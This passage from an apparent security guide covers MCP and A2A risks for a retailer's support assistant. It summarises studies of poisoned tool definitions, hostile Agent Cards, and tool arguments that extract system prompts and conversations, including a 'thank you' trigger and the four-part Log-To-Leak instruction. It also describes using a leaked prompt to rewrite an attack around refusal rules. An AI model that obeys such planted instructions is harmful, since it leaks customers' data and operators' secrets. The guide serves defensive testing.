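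The pin has to cover everything the model reads, including argument descriptions, annotations and the server's general instructions. The client should show the reviewer what changed, since people rarely reread 800 words to find one new sentence. Approval screens do not always show all the text the model reads.

Pinning has limits that no scanner can fix. If the retailer approves a poisoned definition, pinning preserves it. Pinning also doesn't cover results or error messages, which were the more successful attack route against several models. Every legitimate update raises an alarm too, and Shaikh and Montaruli left testing change detection to future work, so their results don't show how often that would happen. If the delivery firm rewrites its descriptions every week, reviewers will soon approve changes without reading them. The retailer could ask the firm to announce changes in advance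 and group them into a few releases a year.

Some researchers also propose that developers sign their definitions cryptographically. A signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, which would expose a takeover by a stranger. It does not help if the developer is hostile or an attacker has stolen the signing key.

### Hostile Agent Cards

The same problem arises when the assistant hands work to another agent through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. If the retailer's assistant can pass difficult billing questions to outside agents, it chooses among them by reading their Agent Cards. A hostile card can influence that choice before any of those agents has started work.

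In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people labelled each card and agreed on 96.8% of them. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, from a cryptocurrency analysis service, contained an instruction for agents to recommend that service first.

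They then built SECCARD, which checks a card before an agent reads it. SECCARD confirms that the card has the required fields, then uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as disguised characters or skills that don't fit the agent's purpose. Finally, a separate language model with no tools or memory judges whether the card's content is deceptive. Because this model can't act, tricking it does less damage.

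To test the language model, the researchers took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack they had identified. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. On a third set of 260 invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% with Mistral Nemo to 92.3% with GPT-5.5.

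Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether SECCARD detects hostile cards, but not how often a running agent would assign work based on one. The altered cards followed the same list of ten attack types that guided SECCARD's design, so new attacks may be harder to catch. With only 310 cards in use, it would be safer for the retailer to keep a short list of approved agents and use a check like SECCARD on newly proposed ones.

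### Running the test on the retailer's own assistant

The retailer can test its own assistant with fake customer data and copies of its servers. It adds a harmless instruction to one tool definition, such as putting a particular tag on a ticket that nobody asked to tag, and then sends ordinary requests. The retailer could adapt the 45 scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli have published. The instruction should fit the assistant's work, because MCPTox showed that generic commands can make a vulnerable model look safe.

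The retailer should run each request with both the altered definition and the original, since the assistant might tag the ticket even with the original. The retailer should judge whether the attack succeeded by what happened on the ticket server. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible security test can report an outcome that its own attack labels partly define. This would happen if the retailer labelled the address checker malicious and then counted every call to it as a successful attack, even when the call did no harm.

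The test should also record whether the assistant finished the user's task. A successful attack is most dangerous when the assistant also completes the task, because the user has no reason to suspect anything. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) recorded task completion for eight models, running each case five times and checking for real effects such as new files or outgoing data.

Five runs can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to rule it out. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The retailer would need about 300 runs without a success to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

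Even a 0.4% success rate, the lowest that Shaikh and Montaruli measured, may be too high, because a poisoned definition stays in the context for every conversation until someone removes it. If an assistant handled 10,000 parcel redirections a month, an attack that worked at that rate would send about 40 parcels to the wrong address.

The retailer should repeat the test with the instruction in an argument description, an annotation and an error message, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini failed with the instruction in different places. It should run all the tests again whenever it changes the model or the host.

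## Testing what a tool server can extract from the agent

A hostile server can also learn about the retailer without making the assistant do anything unusual. Its operator can add an argument to one of the server's tools, and the model may fill that argument with private text while still giving the user a correct answer.

### Why the model fills in what it should keep back

The model fills in a tool's arguments from its context, which includes the system prompt, the definitions of every other tool, the conversation and the results of earlier calls. The input schema can require a value to be text, but MCP has no rule limiting arguments to what the tool needs.

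The host can't check what the server does with the arguments it receives. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that neither the host nor the model normally sees the code behind a tool. A tool could add two numbers correctly and also forward its arguments to someone else. In Zhang and colleagues' most successful attack, the tool included an unneeded argument for details such as the name of the agent's model.

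Developers train models to refuse when a user asks for the system prompt. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, found that models refuse much less often when the same text is the value of an argument, perhaps because they treat the task as filling in a form. They list five conditions for such a leak, all of which must hold:

- The private text is in the context when the model writes the arguments.
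- The attacker controls the definition of a tool that the agent can use.
- The tool has a required argument that accepts free text.
- The attacker can see the arguments.
- The host does not remove the private text before sending the call.

The delivery firm writes its own definitions and sees every argument it receives, so the retailer can only affect the other three conditions.

### An addition tool that collected the system prompt

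*Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) showed how little an attacker has to do. Pearcy, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, to a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description was just "Add two numbers", but Pearcy gave the tool extra arguments that the sum did not need.

| Name of the extra argument | What the model put in it |
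|---|---|
| `system_prompt` | The full system prompt |
| `tools_list` | The names of the tools on all connected servers |
| `tool_call_history` | The addition tool's earlier calls in the session |
| `every_single_previous_tool_call_input_for_every_type_of_tool` | The inputs of all earlier calls, whichever server received them |
| `model_name` | The exact version of the model |
| `conversation_history` | The conversation so far |
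| `chain_of_thought` | The model's reasoning |

Another argument collected the outputs of all earlier calls, which at the retailer would include customer records. Pearcy then had the tool's code send three of these values to an outside web address.

A model could invent a plausible system prompt, so Pearcy compared the output with published versions of earlier Claude prompts. The output was very similar but included some unpublished changes, which suggests that the model copied its actual prompt. Pearcy reports no success rate and warns that the client's response varied between attempts.

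Two weeks later HiddenLayer extended the work to other models using a different method. In *Beyond MCP*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) typed the definition of a fake function into the user's message and asked the model to call it. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 all revealed the system prompt of a test banking assistant. The method also extracted the built-in prompts of Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and o4-mini in their desktop apps, and that of the code editor Cursor with four different models.

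The user was the attacker in these tests, so they show that the weakness is not specific to MCP, but they don't show that a tool server could exploit it in each product. A customer could paste a fake function into a ticket, so the retailer could also test for that.

A tool's description can also directly instruct the model to hand over the conversation. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, demonstrates this with a fake spellchecker. The spellchecker's description tells the model to send it the whole conversation, including tool output, once the words "thank you" appear anywhere. The attack does nothing until then, so a short trial of the server may not reveal it. An attacker could also choose a more selective trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account. Customers often thank support staff, so at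 the retailer even the "thank you" trigger would collect many conversations.

### Whether later tests confirm the effect

Xie and colleagues tested six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. They added a tool with an argument for the system prompt and compared the result with nine attacks that asked for the prompt in the chat. Because the real prompts are secret, they first simulated the agents with prompts that a security researcher had extracted and published. The text that the agents put in the argument had a similarity score of 0.89 to 0.96 with the published prompt, depending on the agent, while no chat attack scored above 0.70.

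In attacks on the real products, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool argument recovered the most text in 18 of 25 pairings of agent and model. It worked in every agent tested with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok-4. GPT-5 leaked its prompt in Cline but in none of the other four agents that offered it. These results are the best of ten attempts, so they show what a persistent attacker can get, and a single call may reveal less.

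In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a subtler attack. They trained a small model to write tool names and descriptions, rewarding it when an agent chose the tool and copied its own context into the arguments. The descriptions present the tool as, for example, the "recommended entry point" for email and imply that it needs complete information to work correctly, but they contain no obvious command.

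GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 chose the hostile tool in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the attack sought the user's request, the conversation or the list of tools. When they chose it, they sent it the request and the conversation almost word for word, and 84% to 92% of the tool names. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the hostile tool in only 22 of 100 cases, but when it did, it passed on most of the conversation.

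Later work confirms HiddenLayer's finding for models released up to early 2026, though results vary widely between models. None of these extraction tests covers the models that best resisted Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks, such as Claude Fable 5. Caution about suspicious instructions might not prevent extraction, because an argument called `conversation_history` contains no suspicious instructions.

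Tool selection is also less of a barrier than these figures imply. A hostile new tool has to compete with others, but the assistant has to call the delivery firm's tool for nearly every parcel enquiry. If someone took over the firm's server, exposure would depend only on how much the model put in the arguments.

### Log-To-Leak: the task succeeds and the data leave anyway

In ContextLeak the agent usually called the hostile tool first and then stopped, so the user's task probably failed and someone might have noticed. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lets the agent finish the user's task.

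The attacker runs a server with a tool called `save_logs` and hides an instruction in the description of another tool on the same server. After the agent has made its last legitimate call, and before it replies to the user, the instruction leads it to call `save_logs` with four fields:

- the user's request
- the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call
- that server's response
- the reply that the agent is about to give.

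At the retailer, one such call could contain a customer's question, the name of the customer database, the customer's record and the answer.

The instruction has four parts: when to make the call, the name of the logging tool, a formal reason such as compliance, and a ban on skipping the step. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, naming the tool alone worked in at most 12.4% of runs, while the best version with all four parts worked in 66.8%. The timing mattered most, since the other three parts together reached only 34.3%. Some models did not need all four parts. Claude Sonnet 4 made the extra call in at least 98.9% of runs even when the instruction was a plain request to log.

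Hu and colleagues tested four models on five servers with 555 prompts. GPT-4o wrote 160 prompts each for GitHub, Mapbox (maps and routes) and PayPal. The other 75, for Yahoo Finance and the browser tool Playwright, came from the MCP-Universe benchmark. The results are averages over five versions of the instruction. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent made the extra call, and the second is the change in the task success rate, in percentage points.

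| Server | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 62.6 / 0.0 | 99.5 / +6.6 | 100 / −21.5 | 84.9 / −1.0 |
| Mapbox | 77.1 / +0.8 | 99.9 / −1.8 | 100 / −18.4 | 86.6 / −1.7 |
| PayPal | 86.0 / +1.0 | 96.2 / −1.0 | 100 / −2.4 | 95.2 / +1.1 |
| Yahoo Finance | 84.0 / +0.9 | 99.5 / −0.4 | No valid calls | 89.6 / +1.4 |
| Playwright | 78.7 / −0.3 | 100 / 0.0 | No valid calls | 93.5 / −0.1 |

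GPT-5 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on two servers, so it could not complete the tasks or the attack. Across the other 18 pairs of model and server, the attack success rate ranged from 62.64% to 100%. When the agent made the extra call, 76.55% to 95.64% of the four fields were accurate.

The attack changed the task success rate by no more than 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18 pairs. PayPal provides the best evidence that the attack is hard to notice, because the agents completed 77% to 93% of those tasks without an attack and about as many with one. On Yahoo Finance and Playwright, they completed only 11% to 22% without an attack, so an unchanged rate there is weaker evidence. GPT-5's success rate fell a lot on GitHub and Mapbox, but a company would notice only if it knew the normal rate.

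An agent can complete its task and still leak data, because the extra call that leaks the data does not affect its reply. The customer gets the right delivery date whether or not the assistant has also copied the conversation to a stranger, so quality checks that examine only the assistant's answers will miss the leak.

The same blind spot exists when nobody is attacking. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave teams of agents tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance, and looked for private data that the task did not require. Such data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, and in 68.9% when the agents' messages and shared memory were counted too. An audit of answers alone would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. Those leaks stayed among cooperating agents, so they are less serious than a leak to an outside server, but an agent's answer is evidently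 a poor guide to what it has shared.

Log-To-Leak's main tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with only one configuration of each.

### Defences that let most of the data through

Hu and colleagues tested defences only with GPT-4o on GitHub, the pair in which the attack was least successful. They tried repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (prompt sandwiching), having GPT-4o check each description, and using IPIGuard, which checks how tool calls depend on one another.

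| Defence | Attack success rate | Change in task success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.64% | 0.0 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 59.58% | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o checks the description | 55.38% | −5.6 |
| IPIGuard | 60.47% | −2.3 |

Each defence reduced the number of completed tasks, and the best one lowered the attack success rate by about seven percentage points. The GPT-4o check marked only 11% of the hostile descriptions as unsafe.

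DataSentinel, a detector that looks for injected prompts, classified all 100 hostile tool descriptions as safe. A detector that looks for instructions caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions (85.53%). At that rate, if the retailer's three servers have 19 harmless tools each, it would flag about 49 of the 57. Good tool descriptions tell a model when and how to use the tool, so a detector that looks for instructions will find them in nearly all of them.

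Jia and colleagues got a similar result when they tested four detectors, including one made for MCP. All four missed at least 97% of the hostile tools. They also tested models trained to resist injected prompts. Two of these chose the hostile tool much less often, in 6% to 10% of cases, but were also worse at filling in the arguments of ordinary tools. The original model, Llama 3 8B, had chosen the right tool only 18% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much this training would impair a capable assistant.

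### A leak test with marked strings

Since the detectors are unreliable, the retailer should examine what its assistant sends. It can plant made-up strings that appear nowhere else and search for them in every outgoing call. A match shows that the model copied the text rather than made it up.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a safe set-up for this kind of test. The secret is fake, and the tools only record their arguments without sending anything. The retailer can do the same with copies of its three servers. The secret in that study was `SECRET_12345`, which is easy to search for but also easy for a model to recognise as a test. Strings that resemble real data are a better choice:

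| Where the retailer plants it | Marked string | Should the delivery firm receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Code of an invented refund rule | No |
| Earlier message in the conversation | Name of an invented neighbour | No |
| Customer record | Email address | No |
| Customer record | Tracking number | Yes |
| Definition of a ticket tool | Invented product name | No |

The tracking number is a control. If the search doesn't find it in the data the delivery firm received, either the assistant never made the call or the search is broken.

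The retailer then runs ordinary support tasks with several versions of the tools:

1. The delivery firm's real definitions.
2. The same definitions with an optional argument for the customer's full message.
3. The same definitions with required arguments named `system_prompt` and `conversation_history`.
4. The real definitions, plus a fourth server with a logging tool and an instruction to call it after each task.

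The real definitions show what already leaks without an attacker. The optional argument shows what an innocent change by the firm could leak, and the last two versions show what a hostile operator could get. The tasks should come from real tickets with the customers' details replaced, because invented tickets may lack the everyday phrases that trigger an attack like the one Trail of Bits demonstrated.

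After each run, the retailer searches the arguments of every call to every server, as well as request headers, metadata and any answers to a server's request for more information. It should use the servers' records as well as the host's. Shaikh and Montaruli found that several frameworks replace tool names with hashes in their transcripts, so without the server's log the researchers would have undercounted leaks. The search should also ignore spacing and capitalization, and decode Base64.

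This search would miss a paraphrase. If the model writes "the customer is angry about a neighbour who took the parcel", the neighbour's name is missing but the complaint has still left the company. AgentLeak combines planted strings with a search for known fields and a language model that judges whether private information is present. The retailer could use a similar judge, or have someone read the longest arguments, since a tracking request shouldn't need a paragraph of text.

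### How to read the result

Suppose the retailer makes 200 runs with each of the first three versions and counts the runs in which each string reached the delivery firm. The numbers here are invented:

| Marked string | Real definitions | Optional message argument | Required prompt and history arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking number | 198 | 197 | 199 |
| Email address | 3 | 21 | 148 |
| Neighbour's name | 0 | 124 | 181 |
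| Refund rule code | 0 | 0 | 87 |

The three email addresses in the column for the real definitions deserve attention first, although three is the smallest nonzero count. Nobody attacked the assistant in those runs, so it is probably sending real customers' addresses too. At 10,000 parcel enquiries a month, a 1.5% rate would send the firm about 150 email addresses it doesn't need. The retailer should find out which argument contained the addresses and whether that argument is necessary.

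The neighbour's name shows that one optional argument can expose text from most conversations. The retailer should therefore check changed definitions for new free-text arguments, even when they come from a firm it trusts. The last column shows that this model would give its system prompt to a hostile server in almost half of the runs. Changing the model might lower that number, but the retailer shouldn't rely on the model alone to protect the prompt.

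The retailer should count a leak as soon as the string reaches the server, because the retailer can't see what the server does with it.

If a test finds no leaks in 200 runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The search may have missed a paraphrase, or the runs may not have included whatever triggers a leak. The counts also don't measure harm. A leaked refund rule could help thousands of customers cheat the retailer, while a leaked first name may do no damage.

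## Checking what outsiders and intermediaries can learn

People who take no part in a call can still learn about it. A stranger may be able to read the ticket server's tool list over the internet, and a network provider can count the requests to the delivery firm without decrypting them. The retailer should check what each could collect and how much it would help an attacker.

### Tool lists that strangers can read

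Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable services, began looking for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its scanner requested each server's tools, prompts and resources (data the server offers for reading) but never called a tool. By 28 April it had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 IP addresses, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000, partly because the scanner had covered more of the internet.

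Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys sorted these by patterns in their tools' names. It classed 1,056 as offering direct access to databases and 687 as offering control of a computer, including about 90 with tools called `run_command`, `execute_command` or something similar. It also found servers like the retailer's, with 43 for customer records, 27 for support tickets and 12 for logistics.

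These figures count servers that respond to anyone, but some may list their tools publicly and still require a token to run them. Censys did not test this. Some of the servers may also be decoys. One, named `prod-corp-mcp-server`, listed a production database and what looked like API keys on 18 hosts, and Censys thinks it is probably a trap for attackers or a fabricated test.

*The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation*, a post by Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias for the security company Akamai, calls a tool list a "searchable catalog of your attack surface". In one example, a tool's description includes the warning "Do not use this for admin records". An attacker who reads this learns that the tool can probably reach admin records, and may suspect that only the model's obedience keeps callers away from them. Detailed error messages also reveal information. "Database connection timeout", for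 instance, shows that there is a database behind the tool. Akamai sells protection for MCP servers, but the retailer can check the claim by reading its own descriptions as an attacker would.

An attacker may not have to contact the server. Users of Censys's search service can look up the tools, prompts and resources that its scanner collected, according to the company's release notes (Censys, 2026). The retailer's logs might show one visit from a scanner, however many people read the list afterwards.

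The retailer can check its servers by sending each one a `tools/list` request from outside its network, without a token. It should also search for its addresses in a service like Censys.

### Published configuration files and Agent Cards

The MCP server registry mcp.so lets developers post example configurations for others to copy. The site offers a template meant for GitHub's own server, with a field for a GitHub token. Some developers misunderstood the template and pasted in their own tokens, even when their servers had nothing to do with GitHub's. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens among 5,659 published configurations, and five still worked in July 2025.

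That is fewer than one working token per thousand configurations, but each token could affect everyone who uses that developer's servers. With write access to the developer's public repositories, an attacker could add a poisoned tool definition to a legitimate server. Li and Gao reported the tokens to mcp.so and received no reply. When they later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

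They used gitleaks, a program that searches text for credentials. The retailer could run the same program on any configuration file that its staff have posted in a registry or a public code repository.

An Agent Card is public for a better reason, since other agents read it to decide whether to make contact. If the retailer published a card for a billing agent, competitors and attackers could read it too. (A2A also lets an agent keep a fuller card for authenticated callers.)

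Whoever runs the registry where agents look each other up can see who is looking for what. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) gives the example of a company that looks up a sanctions-screening agent and then contacts agents for payment settlement and contract review. Anyone who sees this sequence could guess that the company is preparing a cross-border deal.

### Predicting weaknesses from descriptions alone

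Someone with a server's tool list can also work out where the server is probably weak before sending it any requests. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPSec, a program that reads only the names, descriptions and input schemas of a server's tools. It looks for tools that may pass text from strangers into the model's context, as the retailer's ticket server does.

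First, a language model, GPT-5.4, guesses where each tool gets its data and what happens to the data along the way. Ordinary code assembles these guesses into possible routes from an outside source to the model and checks that each route connects. GPT-5.4 then rates every route on four points:

- whether the outsider's text arrives intact or only in reduced form
- whether anyone can write the text, or only someone with an account
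- whether the result can contain free text, or only values such as identifiers
- whether the server filters out suspicious text.

If a route looks dangerous, GPT-5.4 writes a short attack scenario for a person to check.

The researchers tested MCPSec on 177 tools from 20 popular servers. They chose open-source servers so that they could check the predictions, but they did not give MCPSec the code. MCPSec flagged 143 of the tools, and evaluators then judged each prediction with more and more evidence.

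| Evidence | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and schemas | 85.3% of the attack scenarios were plausible |
| The same, plus the source code | 73.4% were plausible, 2.1% partly plausible and 24.5% implausible |
| The same, plus running the tools with harmless data | 72.7% of the tools returned outside content that could carry instructions |

Most failed predictions had causes other than a defence. For example, some tools returned only an identifier or a status, and others changed the text so much that an instruction would not survive. Only six of the 143 tools filtered their results effectively.

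The researchers also passed planted text through the tools they could test safely, and confirmed 95 as vulnerable. A tool counted as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model in a form that might carry instructions, whether or not a model would obey them. MCPSec had flagged 94 of the 95.

MCPSec flagged 94 of the 95 tools with confirmed weaknesses, but this overstates its accuracy because it flagged 143 of all 177 tools. Flagging that many at random would catch about 77 of the 95. In a simpler test, GPT-5.4 read the same descriptions, had a chance to revise its answer, and flagged 98 tools, including 81 of the 95. MCPSec therefore flagged 45 more tools than GPT-5.4 and caught 13 more of the confirmed weaknesses. Some of its other flags may also be correct, since the researchers could not test every tool. But GPT-5.4 may have seen the code of these popular servers in training,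 so MCPSec could do worse on a private one.

Both attackers and defenders can afford this kind of analysis. It cost $1.65 per server on average, so analysing all 12,520 services in Censys's April count would cost about $21,000. Two open models run on the researchers' own machines found all 95 vulnerable tools, though they flagged even more tools than GPT-5.4 did (154 and 164).

An attacker would mainly use the results to choose targets. They would still have to test each prediction on a live server, and their failed attempts might appear in its logs. The retailer can check predictions about its own servers against the source code and fix the real weaknesses first.

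The retailer may have only the tool descriptions to judge the delivery firm's server by. Of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 offered a remote address but no public code. MCPSec's main advantage over the simpler test was that it examined each part of a tool's result separately. It detected, for example, that strangers can write the titles of proposed code changes and the biographies of users on GitHub. For the retailer, the equivalent text might be a delivery note or the name on a customer's account.

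### Gateways and trace collectors

A gateway may log only the headers of each request. These now include the tool's name, so a log that used to show only that requests went to the delivery firm may also show whether each one called `track_parcel` or `redirect_parcel`. Someone with access to the log could count redirections by the hour without seeing any customer's details. An eavesdropper outside the encrypted connection can't read these headers.

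Trace identifiers can link calls that would otherwise look unrelated. Suppose the host starts one trace for each customer question and sends the trace's identifier to every server it calls. The delivery firm and a free address checker would receive the same identifier. If they compared records, they could tell that the two requests came from one question. A monitoring company that collects the retailer's traces would see the whole sequence without needing to compare records.

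The retailer may want to keep these traces as audit records, so it should find out who runs the collector and which servers receive the identifiers. Dangol's threat model includes parties that keep and pool logs, but the experiments cover only registries and network observers.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size, timing or direction. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes this to software that puts efficiency first, not to a flaw in the encryption.

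Dangol tested whether an observer could tell what kind of task agents were working on together without reading their messages. Dangol combined the official sample agents for A2A into nine kinds of task with three versions of each, for 270 runs in all. A classifier saw only which addresses exchanged messages, when, in which direction and how large the messages were. It identified the kind of task in 67% of runs, compared with 11% for guessing. From only the first 30% of each run, it was right 37% of the time.

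When Dangol tested the classifier on versions of a task that were not in its training data, accuracy fell to 18%. The observer can therefore recognise a routine it has seen before but can rarely work out the purpose of a new one. Much of the work at a support desk is routine, so this limit protects the retailer only a little.

The same method identified ordinary traffic between a company's internal services even more accurately (92%, against 66% for agents on the same measures), so agents are not unusually easy to identify. Dangol's concern is that outside companies can watch agent traffic and that an observer may be able to act before the task ends. In a closed test, an observer predicted valuable tasks from their opening messages and claimed a scarce resource first in essentially every case, compared with about half for random choices. A parcel look-up gives an observer nothing comparable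 to claim, but an agent that bids or trades would be at greater risk.

In a similar test with a single MCP server, an observer could tell which of five kinds of task was being done with 99% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. The tasks were artificial and easy to tell apart, so this mainly shows that an observer can distinguish tasks without different server addresses.

A few companies are well placed to observe traffic between agents and tools. Of 1,424 remote addresses in the public MCP registry, Cloudflare served 42%, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together served 75%. Each company sees only the traffic to the servers it hosts or fronts.

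Hiding these patterns takes a lot of bandwidth. In a test with six kinds of task, the classifier was right 99% of the time without protection. Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to whom, made the tasks 22 times slower and still left accuracy at 98%. Sending messages of one size at fixed intervals, with new identifiers each time, lowered accuracy to 32% but used about five times the bandwidth. Only a constant stream of dummy traffic, with new identifiers, lowered accuracy to chance, and it used 16 times the bandwidth.

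Dangol also cites a result about the connection between a user and an agent. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which agent someone was using. They trained a classifier, AgentPrint, on the number and size of encrypted packets in successive slices of time. It recognised 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.87. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and *R* is recall (the share of each agent's sessions that it found). This score assumes that all the traffic comes from those 50 agents. When the researchers mixed in agents that the classifier had not seen, the median score stayed above 0.80.

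The researchers also tried to infer people's occupations from the set of agents each person used. The correct occupational group, out of 12 broad ones, was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants. This matters more for someone who uses a medical agent at home than for support staff, whose occupation is already known.

Employers can use the same methods to find agents that staff run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that this requires a place on the network to capture traffic and a trained model for each agent and provider. The result is still only probable and does not identify the user. A network operator could manage this, but an ordinary thief would probably find it easier to steal a log, so the retailer can reasonably secure its logs and traces first.

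### Whether secrecy slows attackers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, the retailer should assume that attackers will see its tool lists as well as its system prompt.

There is little good evidence that prompts stay secret. The extraction tests that used tool arguments recovered prompts from several products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure) were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

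OWASP recognises system prompt leakage as a risk in its own right, according to the same paper. The paper's view is that a leaked prompt need not be harmful in itself and is valuable for the privileged information it contains. On that view, the retailer could reduce the risk by taking the refund limit out of the prompt and having the refund tool enforce it.

Others think the prompt is worth protecting. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats the protected parts of a prompt as sensitive assets because they may contain proprietary or security-related logic. Another argument is that an attacker who doesn't know the model, the tools or the rules has to try more versions of an attack, and each failed attempt gives the retailer another chance to notice.

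Two experiments measured what an attacker gains from knowing names. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for prompt injection, attacks that correctly named the user and the model succeeded 1.9 percentage points more often, while wrong guesses weakened them significantly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison with attacks that try to steal personal data:

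| Names used in the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 11.1% |
| Correct model | 14.25% |
| Correct user | 15.8% |
| Both correct | 16.79% |

Knowing both names raised the success rate by about a third. The differences of one or two points could be due to chance, but both experiments suggest that a wrong guess lowers the attacker's chance of success.

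The system prompt and tool list may be much more useful to an attacker than names. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated versions of five coding agents whose internal prompts had already leaked. They gave a language model each agent's prompt and had it write a poisoned tool description in the same style. When the agent refused to run the harmful command, the model looked in the prompt for the rule behind the refusal and rewrote the description to get around it.

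The finished descriptions worked in 70% to 87% of cases, depending on how many sample requests the researchers used to refine them. The baseline worked in 50%, but it used a different method, so the gap does not measure the value of the prompt alone. The experiment does show how an attacker can use a leaked prompt to correct a failed attack.

The best evidence on attackers who can see a great deal comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and also meet conditions for hiding it. The competition had no comparison group that couldn't see the conversation, so we can't tell how much that access helped.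 But the success rate varied 17-fold between models, from 0.5% to 8.5%, which is far larger than the gain from knowing names.

Secrecy is therefore worth having where it has few drawbacks, but the retailer should not rely on it. Requiring a token before the ticket server lists its tools is an easy way to keep strangers out, and the assistant loses nothing. Removing useful text from the tool descriptions to keep attackers ignorant would be a mistake, because the assistant needs that text. When the retailer tests its defences, it should give the testers the system prompt, the tool lists and the name of the model, because otherwise a low attack success rate may only reflect what the testers didn't know.

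## Reducing what is sent and received

The retailer can cut what its connections carry in six steps. It should first send each server less, because data that never leave the host need no protection later. It should then keep the servers apart, load fewer tool definitions, narrow its permissions, protect stored state, and limit which tools each caller can see, in that order.

### Sending only what the task needs

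Data minimisation, a principle of European data protection law, means that an organisation handles only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. On an MCP connection, minimisation starts with the input schema, because the model tends to fill in whatever arguments the schema lists.

The `track_parcel` tool needs one argument. A narrow schema would require a tracking number in a fixed format, such as two letters and nine digits, and would set `additionalProperties` to false to reject any other argument. The format matters as much as the number of arguments because it limits how much data each call can carry. About 680 billion numbers fit this pattern, so each one can carry at most about 39 bits, or roughly five characters of text. If an injected instruction told the model to leak a 500-character complaint in false tracking numbers, the model would need about 100 calls, compared with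 one if the tool accepted free text.

But the delivery firm writes the schema, and a hostile operator would write a broad one, so the retailer's client should keep its own narrower copy, show that copy to the model, and drop any argument that isn't in it before sending a call. If the server rejects the call because an argument is missing, someone at the retailer can ask the firm why it needs that argument. *When MCP Servers Attack* lists over-collection of information as a danger in the metadata of resources and prompts as well as tools, so the client should also check requests for resources and prompts.

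Schemas have also become harder to review. Since July 2026 they have been able to include conditions, so a schema might require the customer's message only when another argument has a certain value. They can also refer to definitions stored elsewhere, and the Model Context Protocol forbids clients from fetching external references automatically.

Sending less will make some answers worse. For example, the firm may need a postcode to tell two parcels apart. Instead of sending the postcode with every call, the retailer can wait until the server asks for it, have the host show the employee a form, and repeat the call with the answer. This takes an extra round trip and a little of the employee's time. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may ask again on each retry, so the host should limit how often it passes these requests on.

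The retailer can also trim the request metadata. The client can still send its name and version for the firm's engineers but leave out its description and website address. For tracing, the host can give each server a new trace identifier and keep a private record of which identifiers belong together. The firm's engineers can still quote the identifier when they report a problem, but two servers can't use it to match their records. In *The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec*, a checklist for developers, Gustavo (2026) also recommends removing `baggage` wherever a trace passes to a party with a different level of trust.

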